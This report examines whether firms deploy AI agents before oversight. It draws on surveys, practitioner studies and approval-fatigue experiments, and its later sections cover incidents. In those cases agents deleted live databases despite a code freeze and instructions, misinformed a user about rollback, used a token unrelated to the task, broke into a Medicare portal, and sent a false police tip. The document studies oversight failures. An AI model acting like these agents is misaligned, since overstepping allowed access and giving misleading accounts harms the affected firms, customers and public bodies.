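Repeating the survey might not show whether firms finish their oversight late or never. While the number of firms using agents doubles steadily, the share of them with completed oversight stays at 21% in both cases. The results would differ only once growth slowed, as it eventually must, because the share of all firms using agents can't exceed 100%. If every firm finished after a fixed lag, the share with completed oversight would then climb towards 100%, even though no firm was working any faster. If the unfinished firms never finished, it would stay well below that.

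### VentureBeat's three waves

In its July and August 2026 reliability surveys, VentureBeat asked organisations whether they would let an agent put a code or system change into production based on automated test results, without human review. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that 75% of agent-deploying organisations allowed this or were building towards it in July, compared with 56% in August. The share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

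The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations with agents. Even a random sample of 118 would have a margin of error of about 9 points. The July survey had 108 respondents, according to *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Renascence. If a similar proportion worked at organisations with agents, the margin of error on the difference between the two months would be about 13 points. The 19-point fall is larger than that, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

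A change in who answered could still explain the fall, but the larger share of people with the final say on AI purchases can't. These buyers made up 44% of respondents in July and 53% in August. In both months they were more favourable to unreviewed changes than respondents overall, so their larger share should have pushed the August figure up. Among the buyers alone, support fell from 88% to 61%.

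But the two samples may differ in ways that VentureBeat didn't report. In the same month, the share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59%, and more than a quarter of these organisations are unlikely to have adopted one company's tools in a few weeks. VentureBeat's separate security survey had a similarly odd change. Three in ten organisations isolated their highest-risk agents in the wave that AInauten's *The agent security gap* summarises, but fewer than one in five did in the next, according to VentureBeat's *Agentic security*. Firms don't usually dismantle isolation that quickly, so different people probably answered.

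The August shift, if real, seems to be more in plans than in practice. Among all respondents, including those without agents, the share already allowing unreviewed changes for low-risk agents fell from 34% in June to 27% in August, a drop that could be due to chance. The share building towards allowing them fell further, from 33% to 20%. The share expecting human review to be their fastest-growing investment in reliability hardly changed between July and August, at about 30%.

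The shift could have happened because firms granted autonomy first and restored human approval after a bad experience. It could equally have happened because cautious firms entered the sample, or because firms cancelled plans they had never carried out. The data also cover human approval of only one kind of action, so they don't show whether the same firms had working logs or a way to stop an agent.

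In VentureBeat's August survey, 61% of respondents at organisations that test before deployment said that an agent or other language-model feature had passed internal testing in the past year and then caused a failure that customers saw. The figure was 50% in June and 49% in July, but the apparent rise is partly due to a change in which respondents were counted. The June answers include 8% who ran no tests, and excluding them raises the 50% to 54%. The difference between 54% and 61% is small enough to be due to chance.

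This is one of the few survey questions that show which came first, and contrary to what the headlines suggest, these organisations had a control before launch, but it failed to catch the problem. The refund shop's agent could answer a hundred old requests correctly in testing and still lose the shop money on the first customer who writes in with instructions aimed at the agent. Monitoring could catch some of what testing misses, but in June only 23% of organisations had live monitoring that checked whether an agent's answers were right, while 51% checked only whether the system was functioning.

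In July, according to Renascence, 85% of the companies that had suffered such a failure were moving to cut human review. They may have drawn the wrong lesson from the failure instead of becoming more careful, or they may have had more failures because they already relied more on automation. Without the dates of the failure and the decision, either explanation is possible.

### KPMG's seven quarters

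KPMG's series is longer and covers both deployment and oversight. Its respondents are executives at American organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue.

| Quarter | Deploying agents | A person validates outputs | No access to sensitive data without human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 11% | 22% | 52% |
| Q2 2025 | 33% | 25% | 45% |
| Q3 2025 | 42% | 42% | 63% |
| Q4 2025 | 26% | – | 60% |
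| Q1 2026 | 54% | 57% | – |
| Q2 2026 | 53% | 52% | – |
| Q3 2026 | 62% | – | – |

The deployment figures for the first three quarters come from KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2025). Lichtenberg (2025) reported them in the *Fortune* article *From 'fear factor' to 'cognitive fatigue'*, calling the period one of "hyper-growth". A quarter later, the share of organisations with agents had dropped to 26%. Taken literally, the figures would mean that nearly four in ten of the organisations with agents withdrew them all within three months, and that the share then doubled over the next three.

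KPMG doesn't see the fall as a retreat. *AI at Scale* (2026) says that leading companies were preparing to run agents at larger scale, and that leaders had adopted "more sophisticated definitions of what constitutes a true agent". If so, part of the fall comes from respondents understanding the question differently. The sample may have changed too. KPMG gives 130 respondents for that quarter, but its data tables show 305, and the share of organisations whose entry-level hiring had already changed because of agents rose from 18% to 64% in one quarter, an even larger shift than the fall.

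The 2026 figures include organisations that may have no live agents. The 54% in KPMG's *AI Quarterly Q1 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026) combines 40% scaling or deploying agents, 9% orchestrating several and 6% still developing multi-agent systems (the parts sum to 55% because of rounding). For the third quarter, KPMG describes its 62% both as organisations reporting deployment and as organisations "building, testing, or deploying" agents. The 62% therefore can't be compared with the 42% from a year earlier, who had "deployed at least some agents".

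KPMG's *Investment and AI Agent Deployment Surge as Execution Becomes the Differentiator* (2026) also wrongly dates the early 2025 figures to 2024, which would put the start of the rise a year too early. The release gives 63% for human validation of outputs, while the slides for the same survey give 57%. In KPMG's separate samples of 100 asset managers and private equity firms, reported deployment rose from 24% to 39% and then fell to 19% in consecutive quarters.

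Despite these faults, the first three rows of the table are the closest thing in any of these surveys to evidence of whether deployment or oversight came first. Deployment tripled between the first and second quarters of 2025, while the two controls changed little. Both controls then rose sharply in the third quarter, as one would expect if oversight followed deployment by about three months.

The pattern is fragile, because a measure of caution rose along with deployment. KPMG (2025) reports that the share of leaders who were not yet comfortable with autonomous agents and would require human oversight rose from 28% to 45% in the same quarter that deployment tripled. It later rose to 61%. These answers also describe approaches to risk rather than tested controls, and the questions in the 2026 slides cover the next 6 to 12 months, so some respondents were describing what they intended to do.

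At many organisations, the stated rule must have come before deployment. In KPMG's (2025) survey of 130 leaders in the first quarter of 2025, 52% said they gave agents no access to sensitive data without human oversight, but only 11% had deployed agents. If KPMG put the question to everyone, at least 41% had the rule without having deployed an agent. A stated rule is easy to adopt, though, and may not be a working control.

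KPMG's account of 2026 reverses the usual order and puts oversight before deployment. KPMG writes that stronger guardrails let organisations proceed more confidently. Between the second and third quarters, confidence in managing AI risks at scale rose from 57% to 73%, and reported deployment rose from 53% to 62%. Because both figures rose over the same period, they don't show whether oversight or deployment came first. They also don't show whether the guardrails had ever stopped an agent. KPMG sells advice on governance, as do the sponsors who warn of a gap, so the same commercial interest can lead to either conclusion.

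### The dates that would settle it

To show whether deployment or oversight came first, a study would need to follow the same firms over time. For each agent, it would record the day the agent first worked with live data or systems and the day each necessary control first passed a test. For the refund agent, the payment limit would pass on the day it first blocked a forbidden refund, and the log would pass on the day someone first used it to reconstruct a real transaction.

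Firms probably already have much of this information. Identity systems usually record when they issue a credential, change-management tickets show when a permission took effect, and security teams normally write down the date of a shutdown rehearsal. An ordinary survey could also ask when a firm's first agent went live and when staff first practised switching it off. People misremember dates, but researchers could check a sample of the answers against the records.

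The study should draw its firms from a business register, not from a website's readership, and it has to keep firms that later withdrew their agents and firms that haven't finished testing their controls. Suppose one firm finished testing a month before launch, another finished six months after launch, and a third still hasn't finished nine months after launch. Averaging only the first two gives a lag of 2.5 months, which is far too low. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to account for patients who are still alive when a trial ends, keeps the third firm in the calculation with a lag of at least nine months.

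Recording dates for each agent would also show whether firms learn to set up oversight sooner. A company's first agent may run for six months without a usable log, while its tenth has one from the start. A firm-wide question about maturity can't distinguish that company from one whose ten agents all ran for months without a usable log. Each new power an agent gains also needs its own dates.

Researchers would have to decide which controls each agent needs before looking at the dates. Otherwise, they might count a firm as late for not setting a payment limit on an agent that only drafts internal reports. They should also record when the firm scheduled each control and when any failure occurred, because a shutdown rehearsal in September might be the last step of a plan made in February or a reaction to money lost in June.

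## How do the people who build and use agents supervise them?

The developers who build agents and the staff who work with them all day can describe how human approval works in practice better than executives can. An executive may know that the firm requires approval but not what the approvers do. Several research teams have interviewed, surveyed or tested such developers and staff. One of these studies, *Measuring Agents in Production*, contains the strongest evidence against the claim that firms deploy agents without oversight.

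Researchers from Berkeley, IBM and other institutions interviewed 20 teams and surveyed developers between April and November 2025. Of the deployed systems in the survey, 68% ran at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five. Research prototypes ran for much longer, so developers seem to allow agents less autonomy once they start real work.

The interviewed teams also restricted what their agents could do. Sixteen of the 20 had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. An AI agent for insurance, for example, always looks up a patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is necessary, then identifies risks. It has freedom only within each task. Six teams let their agents read but not change anything. One of these agents diagnoses outages and proposes a repair, which only an engineer can carry out. The only team that let its agent explore freely kept it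 in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the real environment.

Teams also reported deploying internally first, because employees' mistakes with an agent were less serious than customers' and an engineer could step in quickly. GovTech similarly released coding agents to its own staff. About half of the surveyed systems (52%) mainly served employees. Read-only permissions and fixed sequences of tasks are part of an agent's design, so they probably apply from the first day, with no oversight lag.

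### How far the evidence reaches

The study also reports that 74% of deployed agents depend primarily on human evaluation. Only 31 respondents answered that question, and they could choose several methods, so the figure means that 23 of them used human evaluation, often alongside automated checks. Some of this evaluation takes place during development and some on live work, as when an expert approves what an agent suggests.

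Fifteen of the 20 teams interviewed did not use a formal benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known correct answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B testing, in which two groups of users get different versions. These methods can work well, but they find many errors only after deployment. The insurance team sometimes learned of a mistake only after it had cost money or delayed a patient's approval.

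The sample probably favours careful teams. The researchers recruited through their professional networks and at events for people who build agents, and a company whose agent had recently caused serious damage would have had good reason to decline an interview. Six of the 20 cases were still pilots, as were some of the 86 surveyed systems. The researchers advise against treating their percentages as estimates for all firms.

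Even these teams did not put governance first. When 29 respondents ranked their challenges, 38% chose technical performance as the biggest and only one person (3%) chose transparency and governance. Some teams may have ranked governance low because they had already solved it, but practitioners said in interviews that they put quality ahead of security and mostly expected restrictions such as read-only access to keep the systems secure. Meanwhile, 69% of the systems retrieved confidential or sensitive data.

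A limit of ten steps is also a poor measure of how much harm an agent can do. The refund shop's agent could make ten payments in ten steps, and an agent with the wrong permissions could delete a customer database in one step.

Agents have become much more capable since November 2025, and people now let them run for longer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement about its coding agent, describes how the self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight and has finished code ready for review by morning. Nobody could work that way if a person had to intervene every ten steps. The teams in the 2025 study kept runs short largely because their agents were unreliable. That reason weakens as agents improve, even if a single error can still do just as much damage.

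### Before, during and after a run

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, describe four forms of oversight work, based on interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025:

- **A priori control:** setting limits before giving the agent a task, for example with a list of things it must never delete.
- **Co-planning:** drafting a plan with the agent and splitting the work into small parts.
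- **Real-time monitoring:** watching the agent work and stopping it if it goes wrong.
- **Post hoc review:** checking and correcting the finished work.

The developers talked most about reviewing the agent's work afterward and rarely monitored it in real time. The researchers think this was because the tasks were small, so the agent finished quickly and the developer could look at the result. That explanation wouldn't apply to an agent that works all night. Some developers prepared by spending a lot of time on configuration, while others used the default settings, and one had to use an agent that a different team had set up.

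Reviewing somebody else's code is slow, and a developer may have to reread everything after each correction. The developers therefore took shortcuts. They checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it, accepted code because it passed its tests, or skimmed the changes for anything odd. They also tended to trust the agent on subjects they didn't know, where they were least able to spot a mistake. One developer, who had been learning the programming language Go for less than a month, reviewed every line of a feature written in it, thought the lines "looked legit", and shipped the feature.

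Developers took these shortcuts only for some work. One read and approved every line of code that colleagues would depend on, and another let the agent "run wild" only on prototypes for demonstrations. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all 17 used agents regularly, so the study shows what skilled people do at well-funded companies.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions and oversight.

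| When | What respondents said they do | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Set limits through configuration or reusable instructions | 50.5% |
| During | Interrupt, redirect or stop the agent | 69.2% |
| During | Review changes step by step | 30.8% |
| During | Watch which files the agent reads | 26.2% |
| During | Let the agent run with little active monitoring | 40.2% |
| After | Check the result at the end | 52.3% |

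Respondents could choose several answers and chose about 2.7 on average. Some of the 40.2% who let an agent run also supervise in other ways. At least 9% of respondents must have chosen both that answer and interrupting the agent, since the two shares add up to 109%. One interviewee left the agent alone when it wrote tests inside a single folder, which seems reasonable, while another left it alone and hoped for the best.

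About 70% of the developers surveyed said they oversaw agents more closely when the work was important or risky, and 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. These are self-reports, however, and the survey reached developers through professional contacts and social media, where people with strong opinions about permissions may have been more likely to respond.

### Why attention declines

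Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests with less thought as more of them arrive. Firms have many opportunities to encounter it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found approval prompts in 15 production systems, most of which ask about each command or call. A practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed complained that having to click something every ten seconds cancelled out the time the agent saved.

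In the survey, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and 20.6% approved them by default. Some grew less careful as the requests became familiar. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Deadlines also reduced scrutiny. A developer with three hours to deliver a piece of work tested the result and shipped it without reading anything. In addition, 42.1% of respondents sometimes skipped or cut short their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or information overload.

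Even an alert reviewer can't make a good decision if the approval prompt leaves out important information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information. For example, a request to run an installation script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. The collection includes only failures, so it can't show how often reviewers prevented one.

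The largest dataset comes from Anthropic, whose Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate would be correct if 97% of the requests were safe. To find out whether people notice the unsafe ones, the company hired 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

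The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue, but part of it may have another cause. Testers who approve everything without reading reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so careless people may be overrepresented late in the sessions. The testers also worked on code that wasn't theirs, with no customers to harm, and would perhaps have been more careful at their own companies. And Anthropic published the experiment to justify replacing most prompts with auto mode, in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) reviews each action. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. But the prompts would be a poor safeguard even if the catch rate were much higher than 13.6%. Fatigue can't fully explain the low rate, because it was low even early in the sessions.

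Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Many of those rejections presumably ask for a better design and have nothing to do with safety. But users may also review plans more carefully because a plan arrives once, before the work starts, and describes the whole task in ordinary language. The refund shop's supervisor might likewise review one proposed change to the returns policy more carefully than the three hundredth refund of the day.

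Users who approve fewer actions individually don't always supervise an agent less. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which new users let the agent run on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users gave it more autonomy, but Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they also interrupted it more often. They may have stopped reading every request so they could watch for the few things that matter. This can work for an agent that spends an hour writing code, since the developer can stop it and undo the changes, but it works less well for payments.

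### People who approved what they hadn't asked for

Anthropic's testers had to recognise a dangerous command. It might be easier to notice when an agent does something outside its instructions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people do. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The agent attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 were overreach, such as reading private messages or announcing publicly that the user was travelling.

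Participants worked under one of three designs. One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and sent the other ten, including all the overreach, to the participant. The third group wrote rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

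| Design | Overreach shown to participants | Overreach they approved |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 238 | 96 (40.3%) |
| Model screens actions first | 308 | 142 (46.1%) |
| Participants write rules first | 199 | 133 (66.8%) |

Across the three groups, participants approved 371 of the 745 overreaching actions they saw, or about half. Participants had approved nearly all the overreaching actions that ran. In the first two groups, every one that ran had been approved. In the group with rules, participants had approved 133 of the 148 that ran, and an "allow" rule let through the other 15.

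The rules did little because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask," which left them to make those decisions themselves later in the day. They presumably thought "ask" was the prudent option. For private information, "never" would have blocked two overreaching actions without blocking any useful ones, but only 10 of 35 participants chose it.

Fatigue is unlikely to explain much of this. The sessions took about 11 minutes, and the group that saw only 10 prompts approved slightly more overreach than the group that saw 18. The experiment also cannot explain why people with rules approved the most, because they saw only the kinds of action they had marked "ask". Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, including the one that blocked the least.

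Some approvals were probably not mistakes. The overreaching action approved most often was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of the people who reviewed every action allowed. A traveller may be glad of a call they forgot to request, and is entitled to accept it. A company's approver has less freedom, because the money and data belong to the company or its customers. If the refund agent proposes adding a €50 voucher as an apology, the supervisor may like the idea, but the voucher is still outside the policy.

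Human approval also did some good. Where participants decided on every action, they approved 94% of the necessary ones and blocked about 60% of the overreach, so they could often tell the difference. Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The people and tasks were too different for a strict comparison, but Yan's participants may have done better partly because, in a brief session, they read short, plain-language descriptions of what would happen, while the testers saw commands in the middle of other work. A firm can change the wording and number of its approval prompts more easily than it can make its staff more vigilant.

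### An approval step is not the same as effective review

Many agent products include an approval step, where the agent must wait for a person's consent. An approval step is therefore much easier to get than effective review, which means that the person usually refuses the requests they should. For effective review, the approver needs enough time, a prompt that explains the consequences, and a clear idea of what the agent is supposed to be doing.

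Surveys mostly measure whether organisations require human approval of what agents do. Organisations told VentureBeat that they expected to keep human approval for production changes, but their answers don't show how many bad changes the approvers would catch. The quality of review may also vary widely among the respondents who said they let agents make high-stakes decisions only with human review. Even the study of deployed agents measures how many steps an agent takes before a person intervenes, not how often that person finds an error.

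The best evidence that firms restrain their agents therefore concerns limits that don't depend on anyone's attention. An agent with read-only access can't delete a record, even if its supervisor has approved the previous 80 requests without reading them. Approval is most useful on top of such limits, for the few decisions that require judgement, such as whether to refund a €1,900 espresso machine.

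The difference also matters when judging whether oversight came before deployment. The refund shop could launch its agent on 1 March with an attentive supervisor reviewing every large refund, and by the definition of oversight lag, that control would have no lag. By June, the supervisor might be approving everything. A study that compared dates would still count the control as ready before deployment, because the approval step would be in the shop's records even though it no longer worked.

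An approval step can also disappear without a decision by the firm. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already started with permission checks bypassed before it changed the default. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on its Team plan used the classifier unless someone had set a different default, while large customers on its Enterprise plan still had to opt in. A small company could have truthfully reported in July that people approved its agents' actions and relied on automated review by September. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

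If the refund shop tests its supervisor by adding wrong refunds to the queue, it has to make sure that approving one doesn't trigger a real payment. It also needs to repeat the test, preferably late in a busy shift, because a supervisor who catches a wrong refund in the first week may miss the same one in the twentieth.

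## What do documented incidents show about missing controls?

Detailed accounts of failures include dates, which surveys lack. They often record what an agent could access on the day it caused damage and what the company changed the following week. In each of the two best-documented cases, a coding agent deleted a small company's live database and the founder wrote about it publicly.

### Replit and the code freeze

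Replit sells an agent that builds software from instructions in ordinary language. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin used it to build an app for SaaStr, the community he founded for software businesses. After nine days of work, according to SaaStr, the agent deleted the production database, which holds an app's live data. The database contained records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything, and had repeated the order eleven times in capital letters.

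The freeze existed only as text, like the refund limit in the shop's handbook. SaaStr writes that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze, so the agent could still change the code and the data.

Replit also used one database for both development and live use. Engineers normally use separate databases so that an experiment can't damage real records. SaaStr accepts some of the blame for not realizing that Replit used the same one for both.

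Replit did have one working control, the ability to roll a project back to an earlier state. Its documentation, quoted by The Stack, said this covered database changes. But the agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually and thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the options. SaaStr describes the answer as part of an attempt to conceal the deletion, but also notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so a wrong guess seems at least as likely. Either way, Lemkin nearly gave up on the data because he had asked the agent for advice about its own failure.

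Replit seems to have learned of the deletion from Lemkin's posts on X. NDTV reproduces a complaint from 18 July and a reply from 20 July, in which Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the company had seen the complaint. He called the deletion unacceptable, promised a refund and a postmortem, and said staff had begun over the weekend to separate development databases from live ones. According to SaaStr, within 72 hours Replit had also announced easier restoration of earlier versions, access to internal documentation for the agent, and a planning mode in which users can discuss changes without the agent making any. Users still had no way to enforce a code freeze.

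Replit's agent could write to live data, and Replit separated the agent from that data days after the damage. The quick response suggests that the separation wasn't especially hard to build, unless engineers had already been working on it.

Lemkin's project, which NDTV calls an experiment, used real records, so it was a deployment rather than an isolated trial. But the "firm" was little more than one founder, who had no developer and relied on a vendor's default settings. A bank's IT department might have noticed the shared database before anyone started work.

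### PocketOS loses its database in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It lost its production database on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. Its founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

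The agent deleted it using a token, a type of credential, that it had found in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in PocketOS's account, including the power to delete volumes. Crane says Railway did not warn him of this when he created the token.

Railway then carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation. The company already had a safeguard for such cases, as its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. When a customer deleted a volume on Railway's customer website, the deletion took effect only after 48 hours, and the customer could undo it. But the agent used the API, the interface through which software sends commands, where deletion was immediate.

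The volume's backups disappeared too, because Railway stored them on the same volume. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, but Crane presumably learned this too late. The newest backup he could restore was three months old.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive on X within ten minutes. The next morning, people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored the old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

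Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage, but the complete interruption may have been shorter. When Crane published his account, more than 30 hours after the deletion, his customers were already working again with large gaps in their records. Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data, so the loss of recent data lasted longer than 30 hours.

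Railway eventually recovered the database. Abdelwahab writes that the company keeps separate offsite backups for disasters such as a data centre failure, and that the deletion made the ordinary backups look unavailable in the interface. Railway had a recovery control, but for more than a day it couldn't tell a customer whether that control would help. It would have known beforehand if it had rehearsed the recovery with a test database.

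After an AI agent deleted a production database, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and also delayed the deletion of backups. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), published a week after the incident, cites the agent's deletion of the database as the reason.

The 48-hour delay is probably a better safeguard than a confirmation message, which an agent might answer itself. But it helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. PocketOS noticed at once because its customers depended on the database all day. If an agent deletes a rarely used archive on a Friday afternoon, the delay ends on Sunday afternoon, before anyone returns to the office.

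### Who was at fault?

Crane blames Cursor and Railway. Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands, and the agent's instructions included a rule against running such commands unless the user asked. He also notes that in December 2025, a Cursor team member acknowledged a critical bug in the mode that is supposed to restrict agents to planning, after an agent had deleted files despite an instruction to stop.

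After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had acted, and it produced a list of the rules it had broken, which he calls a confession. A language model composes such an explanation afterwards, so the text isn't reliable evidence of what caused the deletion. However, the list is consistent with Cursor's documented instructions, which supports Crane's claim that the rule existed. He concludes that instructions are only advisory and that tokens and APIs have to enforce the limits.

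In its defence, Railway says its API received a valid token and behaved as it always had. Engineers' scripts had relied on that behaviour for years. Abdelwahab adds that PocketOS could have chosen a narrower token, but he concedes that Railway's interface didn't make this choice obvious and that the easiest option gave too much access. Tom's Hardware reads his post as admitting some culpability.

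Crane and Abdelwahab contradict each other on whether a narrower token existed. Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists tokens for an account, a workspace or a project, and says a project token can be limited to one environment.

A token limited to the staging environment should have protected the live database. But these limits cover where a token works, and apparently not which operations it allows. If PocketOS needed to change web domains on its live service, even the narrowest suitable token might have been able to delete the live volume. Railway did offer more detailed permissions, but for third-party apps that act on a user's behalf.

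Railway had also built a safer route for agents, with short-lived credentials and a fixed set of tools. According to Crane, Railway promoted this route the day before the incident. Crane argues that the route relies on the same weak permissions. The agent didn't use it, because it had found an ordinary token that worked. A firm that wants its agents to take the safer route therefore also has to remove the old tokens.

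Crane is less critical of his own company, PocketOS, which kept a powerful token in a file that a coding agent could read and had no recent backup it could restore without Railway's help. He says he would never have stored the token had he known what it could do, and he advises other Railway customers not to rely solely on the provider's volume backups. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* says the combination of broad tokens and shared storage turned a contained error into the loss of live data.

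All three companies seem to share the blame, and a control at any of them could have prevented the deletion or made it easy to reverse. Even before agents existed, the API had no delay on deletions. That was tolerable while engineers wrote the scripts that called it and generally knew what they were deleting. Railway then encouraged customers to connect agents before giving the API the protection its dashboard already had.

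### Amazon and the missing second approval

Large organisations rarely publish this much detail, and the best-known case involving one became public through the press. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had a 13-hour interruption in mid-December. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and the agent deleted an environment to rebuild it.

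Amazon rejects that description in its reply. It says the interruption affected a single service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon attributes the problem to a user's error, a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action.

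The newspaper and Amazon disagree more about blame than about controls. The newspaper reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who used them, and that these engineers didn't need the second person's approval that AWS would normally require. Amazon said the engineer had broader permissions than expected. In both accounts, the agent could do more than it should have been able to, and Amazon confirms that it later introduced mandatory peer review for production access.

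Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage. That is a good reason to blame the permissions instead of the model, but the permissions still weren't ready when Kiro started using them. Amazon also says Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. If so, somebody presumably approved the deletion or changed the default.

The newspaper's sources described a second outage involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false. The Decoder reports a narrower denial, that the second incident did not affect any customer-facing AWS service. This narrower denial does not rule out an internal failure.

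In a separate incident in March 2026, customers of Amazon's shopping website couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts, and Amazon blamed a software deployment (Fortune, 2026). Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) describes a briefing note for a meeting of Amazon's engineers. The note mentioned a "trend of incidents" in recent months, and the contributing factors it listed included new uses of generative AI "for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established".

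Amazon's note is some of the most direct evidence that deployment came before oversight, because the company wrote it for its own engineers and had no sales motive. But the note covers generative AI in general, including tools that only suggest code. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* also reports Amazon's reply that only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools. Amazon said that incident was caused by an engineer acting on inaccurate information, not by faulty AI-written code.

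According to Fortune, the senior vice president responsible for the website, Dave Treadwell, planned to require more senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes.

### OpenAI's agent in a Medicare portal

AI developers have published more about their own failures in 2026, mostly from training and testing rather than ordinary business use.

In June, OpenAI was using an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages that an Australian minister released to parliament. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The agent retrieved some non-public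 data, but OpenAI's review found no evidence that it had accessed patient records or other personal information.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | – |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | Up to 54 days |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | At least 29 days |
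| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email | 35.5 hours |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 4 days |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office has learned of the breach | 4 days |

OpenAI's records were good enough for staff to reconstruct in August what an agent had done in June's Medicare breach, but apparently nobody had noticed the breach at the time. The company found it while reviewing billions of past runs, a review it began after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Without the Hugging Face incident, the Medicare breach might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

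The second delay came when OpenAI waited to tell the agencies what it had found. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) relays the company's explanation that it wanted to finish its investigation first and then give them a detailed account. OpenAI now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It apologises for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

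Services Australia was also slow to respond. OpenAI had emailed a public inbox that the agency checked once a day, and the agency first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, twelve days after the email. The timeline contains no sign that the two organisations had agreed in advance whom to call. A firm whose agents can reach other organisations' systems needs incident response that includes people outside the firm.

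In September, OpenAI was introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally, according to Fried and Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. A month later, it disclosed four more incidents. It had rated two of them critical but had taken months to discover or disclose them, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. A company that finds old incidents may be improving its oversight, since it has started to look for them.

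### A false police tip, and tests that weren't isolated

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes similar cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In one type of case, a model submitted a sensitive form that it should not have.

Anthropic doesn't name the organisations, but a false tip to the Philadelphia police became public. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the tip in July to a police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

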